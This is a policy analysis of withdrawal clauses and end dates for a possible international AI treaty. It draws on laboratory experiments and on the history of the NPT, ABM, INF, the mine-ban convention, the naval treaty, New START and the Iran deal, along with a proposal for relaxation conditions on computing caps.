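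| Rule | First round | Last round | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, no ratchet | 46.4 | 11.1 | 31.5 |
| One step, ratchet | 20.9 | 35.6 | 28.7 |
| Five steps, no ratchet | 67.8 | 52.1 | 59.5 |
| Five steps, ratchet | 47.1 | 68.1 | 58.4 |

With one step per round, players who couldn't later reduce their contributions began at less than half the level of those who could. They then raised their contributions each round while the others lowered theirs, and the averages ended up about equal. *The Ratchet Effect in Social Dilemmas* (2020) also found that players started low to avoid high obligations later. If governments reacted the same way to irrevocable enforcement, they might still sign a treaty, but it would be weaker.

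Five rounds may be too few to judge the ratchet. If every group had repeated its last contribution for one more round, the one-step ratchet groups would have moved ahead, averaging 29.9 against 28.1. But players without the ratchet might have kept contributing longer if they had known another round was coming.

Splitting the round into five steps nearly doubled contributions, with or without the ratchet. Players couldn't take back a step within the round, but each step was small and they could stop if the others didn't match it. This fits Kurzban and colleagues' result. People seem willing to make irreversible commitments in small amounts, as long as they can see what others are doing before committing more. An AI treaty could likewise have rivals give up chips in small, verified batches instead of all at once.

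Simply offering people a longer commitment doesn't seem to help. In *The voluntary provision of a public good with binding multi-round commitments* (2006), players in groups of four could promise part of their money for each of the next five rounds, but the option didn't raise average contributions.

None of these experiments compared automatically enforced groups that players could leave partway through with otherwise identical groups that they could not leave. That comparison would be the closest laboratory equivalent of a choice between a treaty with an exit clause and one without.

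### From students to states

These games also omit the main reason a state might want to withdraw. Players knew every payoff in advance, and the payoffs never changed, so no outsider could suddenly catch up and no agreement could turn out to be harmful. A game without uncertainty about payoffs can't test the option model's prediction that a right to withdraw makes states more willing to join.

The players also had no reason to distrust the enforcer. It was a few lines of code run by a university, it applied the same rule to everyone, and none of the players had built it. A government would have to consider whether a rival could hack an AI enforcer or had designed it to treat that rival leniently. In most of these games the players were in identical positions, whereas an AI treaty would include two leading powers and many states with few advanced chips.

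The experiments are more informative about motives. They give a reason to doubt Barrett's assumption that participants care only about their own payoffs. Students turned down profitable agreements that let an outsider free-ride, and they held back when they couldn't undo a commitment. Governments answer to voters who may feel the same way. Kosfeld and colleagues point to the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases. When the United States rejected it in 2001, Australia's environment minister said he didn't think it would succeed without the Americans. He could have resented a free rider, but he could equally have judged that the treaty would no longer work.

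Players in Gallier and colleagues' experiment earned only about €13 for an hour, so a student who trusted the wrong people lost a few euros. Governments have far more at stake, which could make them more cautious about permanent commitments than the students were. It could also make them more willing to tolerate a free rider, since rejecting an unfair treaty is much harder when the alternative is an arms race than when it means losing five points.

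## States that used a withdrawal clause

The statistics count exits but don't record what the departing state and the other members did month by month. Well-documented cases can supply that detail, but there are too few of them to show how often agreements survive.

| Treaty | Who left | Notice | Took effect | Treaty afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | North Korea | March 1993, suspended in June | January 2003 (disputed) | Survived |
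| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | United States | December 2001 | June 2002 | Ended |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | United States | February 2019 | August 2019 | Ended |
| Mine-ban convention | Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland, Poland | June to August 2025 | December 2025 to February 2026 | Survived |

### North Korea's one-day notice

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but didn't let inspectors in until 1992. The inspectors came from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that members aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. North Korea told the agency that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in 1990, but the inspectors' samples suggested that it had separated plutonium in three different years. The agency asked to inspect two more sites, where it suspected North Korea of hiding waste from the separation. On 12 March 1993, North Korea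 instead gave notice of withdrawal, citing American military exercises with South Korea and the agency's alleged bias.

North Korea's withdrawal notice was due to take effect on 12 June. In May, the UN Security Council asked North Korea to reconsider but imposed no sanctions. American diplomats then met the North Koreans in New York, and on 11 June, with one day of notice left, North Korea suspended its withdrawal for as long as it considered necessary. In 1994 it signed a deal with the United States, under which it froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and a promise of two modern reactors.

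The notice had worked as a bargaining move, which is how von Borzyskowski and Vabulas see most threats to leave. But the deal collapsed in late 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. The oil deliveries stopped and North Korea expelled the inspectors. On 10 January 2003, it announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, because it had already served all but one day of its notice ten years earlier.

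Article X doesn't mention suspending a notice. One reading is that North Korea had in effect cancelled its earlier notice in 1993, so it had to give three months' notice again, with a new statement of reasons. If the January announcement counted as that new notice, North Korea left on 10 April 2003. Some governments doubted that it had left, and the other members never settled the question. At their meeting that spring, the chair kept North Korea's nameplate himself so that the members didn't have to decide whether to display it.

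The uncertainty over when, or whether, North Korea's withdrawal took effect matters more for an AI enforcer than it did for diplomats. Depending on the reading, the enforcer would have had to release North Korea on 11 January, on 10 April or never. The case also shows a risk in the advice to keep notice reversible. If a state can pause its notice and later resume where it stopped, it can pause on the last day and keep the option of leaving on one day's notice indefinitely. North Korea had that option for nine and a half years. In the notice model, this would restore almost the whole head start. A treaty can avoid the problem by letting a state cancel its notice freely but requiring the full notice period if it gives notice again.

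The other members barely used the time they had. The IAEA referred the case to the Security Council in February 2003. The Council discussed it on 9 April, a day before even a new three-month notice would have expired, and took no action, largely because China opposed doing so.

The UN Security Council acted only after North Korea tested a nuclear weapon on 9 October 2006, almost four years after announcing its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Five days later, in Resolution 1718, the Council unanimously banned sales of heavy weapons and luxury goods to North Korea and froze assets linked to its weapons programmes. It also demanded that North Korea retract its withdrawal, return to the treaty and follow the obligations that apply to members. The demand to return implies that North Korea had left the treaty, but the Council could have demanded a retraction whether or not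 it had.

Later resolutions cut off most of North Korea's exports, but the country carried out five more nuclear tests and kept its weapons. In 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions.

The NPT survived North Korea's withdrawal, and no other state has left it. As North Korea's neighbours, Japan and South Korea had the strongest reason to follow, but both are under American military protection and depend heavily on trade, so they had less need of their own nuclear weapons and more to lose from sanctions. The NPT also depended less on North Korean restraint than an AI treaty would depend on American or Chinese restraint.

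### Attempts to make leaving the NPT costlier

After 2003, several governments tried to close the gap that North Korea had used. France and Germany made proposals in 2004, and the European Union took up the subject in 2005. The main ideas were that members should meet as soon as any state gave notice of withdrawal, and that a state should not be able to keep what it had acquired for peaceful use as a member and turn it to military use.

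Pierre Goldschmidt, a former deputy head of the IAEA, wanted the Security Council to agree in advance on how to respond when a state that the agency had found in breach gave notice of withdrawal. The Council would treat the withdrawal as a threat to peace and require inspections to continue. Governments would agree on the rule before they knew which state it would apply to, when they had no ally to protect.

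The Council adopted a weaker version in Resolution 1887 in September 2009. It promised to address any notice of withdrawal without delay and affirmed that a state that withdraws remains responsible for violations it committed as a member. It also encouraged countries that export nuclear equipment to reserve the right to demand it back if the buyer withdrew, and urged them to sell only on the condition that inspections would continue after a withdrawal. Exporters could choose whether to follow these last two recommendations.

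Many non-nuclear states opposed going further, arguing that Article X gives every member a sovereign right to leave and that adding conditions would amount to amending the treaty without following its amendment procedure. Members could not agree on a common response at their 2010 review conference. An AI treaty should therefore set out the consequences of leaving in its original text, because states that joined on easier terms have little reason to accept harder ones later.

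When a government leaves a treaty, exporters of AI chips would be in a better position than exporters of reactors. The government is unlikely to return a reactor, but a chip exporter could stop renewing the licences for locked chips.

### Iran's unused right to leave

Iran, a member of the NPT since 1970, has not given notice of withdrawal, but its politicians openly debated whether to withdraw in 2026. After American and Israeli strikes on its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA under a law passed by its parliament, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). On 28 February 2026, Israel and the United States began a wider war with attacks on Tehran and other cities. Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026) reports that Washington and Tehran signed a memorandum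 on ending the war in June, but that the 60 days set aside for talks ended on 17 August without a final agreement.

On 9 September, the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for failing to meet its inspection duties. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) says the Council is unlikely to act, because Russia and China voted against the resolution and can veto any response. They could also veto a response if Iran withdrew. Resolution 1887 commits the Council only to address a notice of withdrawal, which it could do without agreeing on anything.

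On or shortly before 20 September, Iranian lawmakers sent parliament's presiding board a bill to withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), according to Iranian state broadcaster Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). Its sponsor, Hossein Ali Haji Deligani, argued that, after two rounds of attacks, membership had brought Iran nothing but harm, according to Egyptian outlet Vetogate's *مقترح برلماني إيراني للانسحاب من معاهدة عدم انتشار الأسلحة النووية* (2026).

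Iran went through years of sanctions and two bombing campaigns as a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, while nobody has bombed North Korea since it left. But North Korea already had enough artillery within range of Seoul to make an attack very dangerous, so its exit probably isn't what protected it. Even so, if members in a dispute appear to fare worse than states that have left, other governments may conclude that they should leave.

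Another member of parliament, Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, replied that Iran would not withdraw because more senior officials had ordered against it. In his view, Iran should leave only if it already has a nuclear weapon, and even debating withdrawal in parliament could do the country further harm. Any notice period puts a state that fears attack at risk, since three months' notice would give Iran's enemies three months to strike. A government that expects others to respond to its notice with force has a reason to stay in the treaty and prepare secretly until it can defend itself. An AI treaty that threatened leavers with military action would create the same incentive, so it would need monitoring good enough to catch those preparations.

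Other officials neither committed to leaving nor ruled it out. Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, said in September that Iran had not decided and that the decision would depend on American behaviour, Xinhua reported. By 1 November, he was suggesting that Iran could withdraw if hostilities resumed, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Iran Could Withdraw From NPT if Hostilities Resume* (2026). In October, a reporter asked the foreign ministry's spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, whether the ministry would use the bill as diplomatic leverage. Sputnik's *بقائی* (2026) quotes him as answering that the debate was very serious and that Iran was a member "for now".

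On 12 November, the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that appoints the supreme leader, called a review of treaty membership an "unavoidable necessity". The supreme leader would have the final say, according to *Clerics say Iran should consider withdrawal from nuclear treaty* (2026), an Associated Press story published by Naharnet. On 23 November, Ebrahim Azizi, chair of parliament's security committee, said lawmakers could pass a withdrawal law urgently but first needed a decision from the top leadership, according to *Парламент Ирана готов в экстренном порядке принять закон о выходе из договора* (2026), published by the Israeli site NEWSru.co.il. By early December, parliament had apparently not voted and Iran had not given notice.

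A state can gain leverage from a withdrawal right it never uses. In an invented example, a rival would gain 5 by attacking Iran but would lose 8 if Iran responded by leaving the NPT. The rival does better not to attack if it thinks the chance of that response is above 5/8, or about 63%. Iran can deter the attack without promising anything, as long as the rival's estimate stays above that level. Bills, clerical statements and ambiguous interviews may all help keep it there. None of them starts the three-month notice period for withdrawal, and Iran can drop them at any time.

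The leverage shrinks if the other members have little left to lose. Iran has already kept inspectors out of the bombed sites, so the other members would lose less from its withdrawal than they would have before June 2025. If that lowered the rival's loss from 8 to 4, the rival would attack even if it were certain that Iran would leave. Leverage also requires somebody who wants a deal. On 1 December, President Trump told reporters that the United States was no longer seeking an agreement with Iran, according to Xinhua's *Trump says U.S. no longer seeking agreement with Iran* (2026).

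An AI enforcer that controlled a member's chips would weaken that member's threats to withdraw, since few governments would believe a state that threatened to shut down its own data centres. This would protect the other members from blackmail, but it would also remove the protection that Daßler and colleagues think exit rights give weaker members.

### Two treaties that one exit ended

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles, so that neither side could hope to attack first and then block the retaliation. On 13 December 2001, President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal, arguing that the United States needed defences against terrorists and hostile smaller states. The treaty ended on 13 June 2002, and two days later the United States began building a site for interceptor missiles in Alaska.

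Russia reacted mildly at first to the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. President Putin called it a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. The day after the treaty ended, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, which would have removed multiple warheads from land-based missiles but had never taken effect. Putin and President Bush had already signed a new treaty limiting deployed warheads in May 2002. In 2018, Putin presented several new nuclear weapons designed to get past American defences and described them as a response to the withdrawal.

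In the notice model, the United States had a very long head start. Russia could not afford to match the US defences and wanted good relations with Washington, so six months' notice made little difference to whether leaving was worthwhile for the United States.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under it. The United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile. American officials also pointed to China, which was outside the treaty and had built a large arsenal of such missiles. Finke's main reason for putting an exit clause in an AI treaty is the similar danger that a country outside the treaty will build what its members have agreed not to.

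In February 2019, the United States gave six months' notice that it would withdraw from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. It also suspended its own obligations, citing Russia's breach, and Russia immediately did the same. The notice period therefore restrained neither side. On 18 August, sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States tested a ground-launched missile with a range above 500 kilometres. It had almost certainly begun preparing the test while the treaty was still in force.

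Russia said it would not deploy such missiles in regions where the United States had none. NATO governments, which had supported the American withdrawal, dismissed the offer because they believed Russia had already deployed the missiles. Russia abandoned the moratorium in August 2025.

The ABM and INF treaties each had only two sides that mattered, so neither could survive a withdrawal, but the aftermaths differed. The United States and Russia continued to negotiate limits on other weapons after the ABM Treaty ended, whereas both developed the banned weapons after the INF Treaty ended. If the United States or China left an AI treaty, the consequences would likewise depend on how fast the other could respond. If the leader left while the other country was far behind, it might extend its advantage during a long quiet period like the one after 2002.

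### The mine-ban convention and its wartime rule

In the summer of 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would withdraw from the 1997 convention banning anti-personnel landmines, which had about 165 members. All five border Russia, which never joined, and all cited the threat from Russia. Norway also borders Russia but stayed, as did nearly all the other members.

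All five states had the same reason to leave, and the Baltic and Polish defence ministers announced their recommendation together, so the five departures within two months don't appear to be the start of one of Druzin's cascades. Members far from Russia lacked that reason and didn't follow. The ban is also worth almost as much to them as before, because mines on the Finnish border do little harm to people in Mozambique or Peru. An AI pause would be worth much less to the remaining members if a leading power left.

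The other members imposed no penalties. The UN secretary-general and the Red Cross criticized the withdrawals, and some governments expressed regret, but the five had followed the procedure and most of their critics were allies.

The main disadvantage Finland and Poland faced on leaving the mine-ban treaty came from having complied with it. Each had destroyed about a million mines by 2016 and would have to buy or build new ones. By relying on the treaty, both had made themselves weaker than a neighbour that had never accepted the ban. Mines are much cheaper to replace than chip factories.

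Withdrawal from the convention normally takes effect after six months, but if the departing state is engaged in an armed conflict at that point, the withdrawal is delayed until the conflict ends. The drafters wanted to keep states bound during the wars in which they would be most tempted to lay mines.

Ukraine was already at war, so it could not leave the mine-ban convention in time for withdrawal to be useful. President Zelensky signed a decree on withdrawal in June 2025, but in July Ukraine notified the UN that it was suspending the convention's operation instead. Several members objected that the convention does not allow suspension. They have a strong case, since its first article prohibits the use of mines "under any circumstances" and its exit clause explicitly covers war. But nobody has tried to compel Ukraine to comply, and few governments would want to punish a country for how it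 defends itself against an invasion.

A human institution can leave a conflict between a state's legal obligations and its survival unresolved. An AI enforcer that followed the text would have kept Ukraine bound by the treaty. If it could also have disabled Ukraine's mines, it would have helped the invader, which was not a party. A rule that blocks withdrawal during war is most dangerous when the enemy is outside the treaty.

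The rule also gives a state that expects a war a reason to leave while it is still at peace. The five neighbours left in time, although they cited the Russian threat as their reason, not the wartime rule. An AI treaty that blocked exit during a crisis, or once AI reached a certain level, could similarly cause members to leave just before the block applied, bringing forward the exits that its drafters most wanted to prevent.

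### Exits after unproven breaches

In the North Korean and INF cases, a member faced an accusation of cheating before the exit, and the members had no agreed way to establish the truth. North Korea denied the American claim of 2002 that it was enriching uranium. The question stayed open until 2010, when North Korea showed visiting American scientists a working enrichment plant. The visit didn't establish how far the programme had advanced in 2002, when the accusation helped to end the deal.

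The INF dispute lasted for years. The United States first publicly accused Russia of a violation in 2014, 13 years after the treaty's inspections had ended as scheduled. Russia eventually admitted that the missile existed but claimed a maximum range of 480 kilometres, just under the range the treaty banned. American officials, much of whose evidence was secret, replied that Russia had tested it over a long distance from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for some missiles, and over a short distance from a mobile one. They argued that Russia had produced a banned weapon by combining the two sets of tests.

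Shared AI monitoring could have helped by giving both governments the same flight data from the start, but it might not have settled whether two permitted sets of tests add up to one violation. A cap on AI training could produce similar disputes, for instance if a developer trained several models below the limit and then combined them.

In Iran's case, the order of events is disputed. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC* dates an earlier finding of non-compliance to 12 June 2025, just before the first strikes. The Arms Control Association dates one to June 2026 and attributes it to Iran's refusal to give inspectors access after the bombing, which would make the breach at least partly a result of the attack. These may be two separate findings. Iran's ambassador to the IAEA says the strikes made safe access to the sites impossible, while the United States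 and its European allies say Iran's duties still apply.

The IAEA reported that it could not verify the state of the sites, which is different from finding that Iran had diverted material to weapons. An AI enforcer would similarly lose contact with a data centre if somebody bombed it, cut its power or jammed its connection. If the enforcer treated lost contact as a breach, an attacker could get its victim penalized, but if it treated lost contact as innocent, any member could hide a violation by switching off the sensors.

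## Agreements with an end date

In each of those disputes, somebody had to decide to leave or to stop complying. A sunset clause instead automatically ends the obligations of every member on the same day. A government that wants to be free of the limits only has to wait, while one that wants them to continue has to persuade the others to renew them.

In theory, a fixed end date removes the head start a state would gain by leaving first, because the limits end for all members at once. But members also know that date years ahead and can prepare for it. States still have reasons to accept agreements of limited length, as described in the models of uncertain gains. Their behavior as the end date approached varied considerably.

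| Agreement | Set term | What continuing required | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | To the end of 1936 | That no party gave notice | Ended on time after Japan's notice |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | 25 years, to 1995 | A majority decision | Became permanent |
| New START | 10 years, to 2021 | Agreement by both parties, for five years at most | Extended once, expired in 2026 |
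| Iran nuclear deal | Different dates for different limits | A new agreement | UN sanctions returned in 2025, with some limits still to run |

### Japan and the naval treaty

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleship fleets of five powers. The United States and the British Empire could each have 525,000 tons and Japan 315,000, and no new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons.

Under Article XXIII, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), the treaty would continue past its end date of 31 December 1936 unless a member gave notice two years before. If none did, any member could later end it with two years' notice. Either way, one government's notice would end the treaty for all five.

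Japan gave notice to terminate the Washington Naval Treaty on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline. Missing the deadline would have made little difference, since notice in March 1935 would have ended the treaty in March 1937 instead of at the end of 1936. In practice, the treaty had a minimum term and then continued by default until two years after a party gave notice.

Japan wanted to abolish the ratios. Its ambassador in Washington, Saito, explained in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* that Japan had asked the other powers to give notice jointly and acted alone only after they all declined. He added that Japan had no intention of enlarging its navy. In *Press Release Issued by the Department of State*, the American secretary of state, Hull (1934), regretted the decision but accepted that any nation may choose not to renew a treaty. He pointed out that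 the limits still had two years to run, which left time to negotiate. The talks failed, and Japan walked out in January 1936.

Meanwhile, from 1934 to 1936, Japanese designers drew up 24 plans for a giant battleship. The navy ordered the first ship, the *Yamato*, in March 1937, with a design displacement of 64,000 tons. According to a 1936 report by an American attaché, quoted on the naval history website NavWeaps, Japan's navy minister told parliament in secret that the "coming no-treaty period" would let Japan build ships suited to its own needs, and that it would then no longer need equal numbers of ships.

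Britain had designed new battleships partly in case nobody renewed the treaty. It began building two on 1 January 1937, the first day it was free to, though it planned to keep them within the old size limit. France started building a battleship less than three weeks before the treaty expired, although it had already used up its allowance.

Japan's drawings broke no rule, and inspectors in the shipyards would not have found them. AI developers could do the equivalent by improving training methods and collecting data while a cap on computing power was still in force.

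The United States, Britain and France signed a replacement in March 1936. It limited battleship guns to 14 inches, but the limit would rise to 16 if any of the old treaty's members had not accepted it by April 1937. Japan refused, so the limit rose. This clause let the remaining members respond to an outsider without leaving the treaty. The treaty was to last until the end of 1942, with consultations on a successor starting in late 1940, according to a copy held by the National Library of New Zealand. By then most of the signatories were at war.

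### How the NPT became permanent

The NPT's drafters left its duration to the 1995 conference. Article X allowed the conference to extend the treaty indefinitely or for "an additional fixed period or periods" (read out by the conference president in United Nations, 1995), but gave it no option to let the treaty lapse.

Many states without nuclear weapons worried that extending the NPT indefinitely could let the nuclear powers keep their arsenals forever without having to answer for them, as the Arms Control Association's *The NPT in 1995* explains. A memo described in the Association's *South Africa and the 1995 NPT Review Conference* suggested rolling 15-year periods, each requiring a positive vote to renew. This would have given the non-nuclear states a regular opportunity to demand progress on disarmament.

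A single fixed extension would have been riskier. In the PIR Center's *Experts on the NPT Indefinite Extension* (2025), one expert from a Russian research institute calls that option a death sentence, because the treaty would have expired after 10 or 25 years. Article X provided for only one conference on the treaty's length, so the members would have needed to agree on a new way to keep it in force.

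South Africa and Indonesia proposed tying indefinite extension to stronger reviews and a set of disarmament principles. The members couldn't agree on how to vote, so the conference president, Jayantha Dhanapala, asked them to accept by consensus that a majority supported indefinite extension. Canada had already collected at least 90 supporters, more than half of the members, according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group. The decision, reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database (1995), extends the treaty "as a majority exists", so governments that disliked the outcome did not have to vote for it.

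Some non-nuclear states later argued that the 1995 extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty depended on the promises that came with it. If it did, nobody has found a way to act on that condition. One promise was to finish negotiating a nuclear test ban treaty by 1996. Negotiators did finish it, but it has never entered into force. The non-nuclear states could no longer use the extension as leverage because they had already agreed to it.

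States with few advanced chips would be in a similar position in an AI treaty. A periodic vote on renewal might be their best means of getting access to models or a say over the enforcer, and they would lose that vote under a permanent treaty.

### New START runs out

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Its ten-year term was due to end in February 2021. The first Trump administration had wanted a broader deal that included China, and the United States and Russia agreed to extend the treaty only days before the deadline, after President Biden took office.

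In 2021, the United States and Russia used all five years that New START permitted in a single extension. Keeping legally binding limits after February 2026 would therefore have required a new agreement, and a new treaty would have needed the approval of two-thirds of the US Senate. The 2021 extension had not gone to the Senate.

By the time the treaty expired, little of its monitoring was left. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and stopped sharing data, though it promised to respect the treaty's limits. In September 2025, President Putin offered to observe the limits for another year after expiry if the United States did the same. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but no formal agreement followed.

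The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Trump rejected an extension and called for a better treaty, while Russia's foreign minister said his country would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. The end of an agreement therefore doesn't have to start an arms race immediately. But nuclear arsenals take years to expand, and each side can watch the other's missile silos from space, whereas a state released from a cap on AI training could use its existing chips to exceed the old limit the same day.

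### The Iran deal and the snapback

In the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The deal's restrictions had different end dates. The UN arms embargo was to end after five years, the UN's restrictions on missiles after eight and the main limits on centrifuges after ten. The caps on enrichment and on Iran's uranium stockpile would last fifteen years, and some monitoring would last twenty or twenty-five. Staggering the end dates let the parties keep the limits they cared about most for longest. It also gave critics a series of dates to object to, and Trump cited the sunset provisions when he took the United States out of the deal in 2018.

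The other governments wanted a way to restore UN sanctions if Iran broke the deal, without giving Russia or China a veto. Security Council Resolution 2231 solved this by reversing what the Council votes on:

1. A participant in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is another's "significant non-performance". A 30-day clock starts.
2. If no Council member proposes a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted within ten days, the Council's president must propose one.
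3. The Council votes. The resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto.
4. If the Council has not adopted it after 30 days, the old sanctions apply again.

One permanent member can normally block sanctions, but under this procedure Britain or France could restore the sanctions alone, because one permanent member could block the continuation of sanctions relief.

Britain, France and Germany began the process of restoring sanctions on 28 August 2025. Iran had been exceeding the deal's limits since 2019, after the United States left, and held more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade. The three countries offered to delay the sanctions if Iran restored access for inspectors and returned to talks with Washington. On 19 September, a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted failed, with four votes for and nine against. A week later, a Russian and Chinese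 proposal for a six-month delay failed by the same margin. The sanctions returned at midnight GMT on 27 September.

Iran, Russia and China declared this void, arguing that the Europeans had themselves broken the deal by keeping sanctions they should have lifted in 2023, and had skipped the steps for settling disputes. The Europeans replied that they had begun that process in January 2020 and that Iran's breaches were far larger. On 18 October, when Resolution 2231 was due to expire, the three governments announced that every UN restriction under it had ended. Two groups of governments, each including permanent members of the Security Council, now disagree about whether six sanctions resolutions are in force.

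The United States had tried the same procedure in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal. It argued that Resolution 2231 still named it as a participant. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members objected, the Council's president refused to act, and almost everyone ignored the announcement that sanctions were back.

An AI enforcer that acted on every correctly worded notice would have restored UN sanctions on Iran in 2020. Requiring a vote to keep sanctions lifted, instead of a vote to restore them, prevents a veto from blocking their return. But someone still has to decide whether the notice is valid, as with North Korea's withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

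The end date also partly explains the timing. The power to restore sanctions expired in October 2025, more than five years before the cap on enrichment. If the Europeans had waited for diplomacy, they would have lost that power. An AI treaty could avoid this problem by keeping each penalty available for at least as long as the limit it protects.

### Finke's conditions for relaxing an AI agreement

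None of these agreements specified the conditions under which it would be safe to drop the limits. Finke looked for such conditions in arms control and environmental treaties and found that none of them listed criteria for ending the whole treaty.

His proposal distinguishes termination conditions, which end the agreement for good, from relaxation conditions, which raise the limit but keep the agreement in force, for instance by allowing more computing power for training. Raising the limit far enough would amount to ending the treaty, so he treats termination as an extreme form of relaxation. He expects a series of gradual increases.

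He judges possible conditions by four criteria:

- **Accuracy:** whether the condition tracks the real level of risk, even when companies try to satisfy it on paper or opponents of AI try to prevent it from being met.
- **Verifiability:** whether the parties can tell without dispute that it has been met.
- **Preservation of sovereignty:** whether a government that changes its mind about AI has a plausible way out.
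- **Precedent:** whether something similar has worked in earlier treaties.

Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. The ranking assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s and also expect large economic gains from it. His ratings are qualitative:

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
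| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be specified later | – | – | High | Medium |

The "medium" rating for the accuracy of an incident-free period seems generous. Finke himself doubts that years without accidents under a cap would provide much evidence about what happens without one, and notes that someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an incident on purpose. A joint project would let its members slow down together, but it could become more powerful than any of them.

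Only progress in preparedness, meaning safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, is rated "high" for accuracy, but it is hard to turn into a test. A council of experts could estimate the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years with and without the agreement, but governments might weigh the risks differently and resent being overruled. The council could instead set narrower problems, such as proving mathematically that a system can't produce certain outputs, or giving a complete account of the concepts a model uses internally.

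Another possible condition is a test in which paid attackers try to make a model give harmful answers. In one test Finke describes, attackers spent about 3,000 hours without getting a model to answer all ten forbidden questions. When the developers opened a similar challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A treaty using this condition would have to specify who attacks the model and for how long, and the result could depend on those choices as much as on the model.

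Finke therefore recommends leaving the conditions until later. The treaty would cap computing power at once and last five years. During that time, a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the cap, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the parties had not accepted them after five years, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. He borrows the two stages from the 1985 ozone convention, which committed states to research and left the binding cuts to a protocol two years later. The AI version would impose the limits first, because AI changes much faster than the ozone layer.

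A member could also withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice, which matches the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. If a member gave notice on the day an outsider started building at that pace, it would be free of the agreement by the time the outsider could begin training. If it took two months to detect the construction, its withdrawal would take effect two months after training could begin. The fastest planned time for a gigawatt-scale site is 12 months. More than a quarter of the 86 agreements in Koremenos and Nau's sample have notice periods of four months or less.

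The proposal is weakest in year five, when the treaty ends unless the parties agree on either the conditions or an extension. A power that wants to race can reject both. Finke suggests that agreement among a smaller group of signatories could be enough, but that would resolve little without the United States or China. He is willing to drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider could catch up, partly because the Washington Naval Treaty was relatively successful. That treaty is weak support, since any member could end it for everybody.

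### If the parties could stop each other

Finke assumes throughout that the parties can't halt one another's AI development and would comply mainly to protect their reputations. He mentions proposals in which members would hold the keys to each other's chips, but sets them aside as too optimistic. His analysis would change in several places if an AI enforcer could halt a party's AI development.

In Finke's scenario, a member that dislikes the conditions can break the treaty, so drafters have to keep members reasonably content for the whole term. If breaking the treaty were impossible, drafters would have less reason to do so. Governments would know this before signing, so they would exercise their sovereignty then, probably by demanding a shorter term or easier exit in the text itself.

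Verifiability would matter more under AI enforcement than its third-place ranking suggests. Diplomats can tolerate a vague condition for years, as they have with the NPT's promises, but an AI enforcer has to either allow a training run or block it. Preparedness is the most accurate condition but one of the harder ones to verify. The obvious compromise is to leave the hardest judgement, whether the condition has been met, to a human-run body and have the enforcer act on its decision.

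The four-month notice period would also need to be reconsidered. It protects a departing member only if that member can start training when the notice expires. A member whose chips were intact but locked could do so, but under the rule proposed by Scher and colleagues, it would have given up its large clusters and would face another four months or more of construction. An enforcer could instead raise the cap for all members when an outsider's facility reached an agreed size, as the naval powers raised their limit on gun size in 1937, so that no member would have to leave to keep up. A gigawatt-scale site is a hundred times larger than the smallest that satellites can reliably detect, so this condition would be fairly easy to check.

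### Preparing for the last day

The main objection to a fixed end date is that the parties will spend the last part of the term preparing to race. Finke raises this objection himself, and adds that the date would give lobbyists something to organize around. Extending the limits to cover preparation would help, but would make them harder to enforce.

The problem is worse for short terms. If preparing means building a data centre, it takes four to twelve months, which is 7% to 20% of a five-year agreement but 17% to 50% of a two-year extension.

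An invented example helps compare the remedies. Suppose a state needs six months to prepare, spends 1 unit a month doing so, and gains 12 units if it is ready when its rival isn't. If the treaty is certain to end, a state that prepares gains a net 6 units if its rival doesn't. Both states therefore prepare, neither gets a lead, and each wastes 6 units. If the treaty might continue, preparing is worthwhile only when the chance of expiry is above one half.

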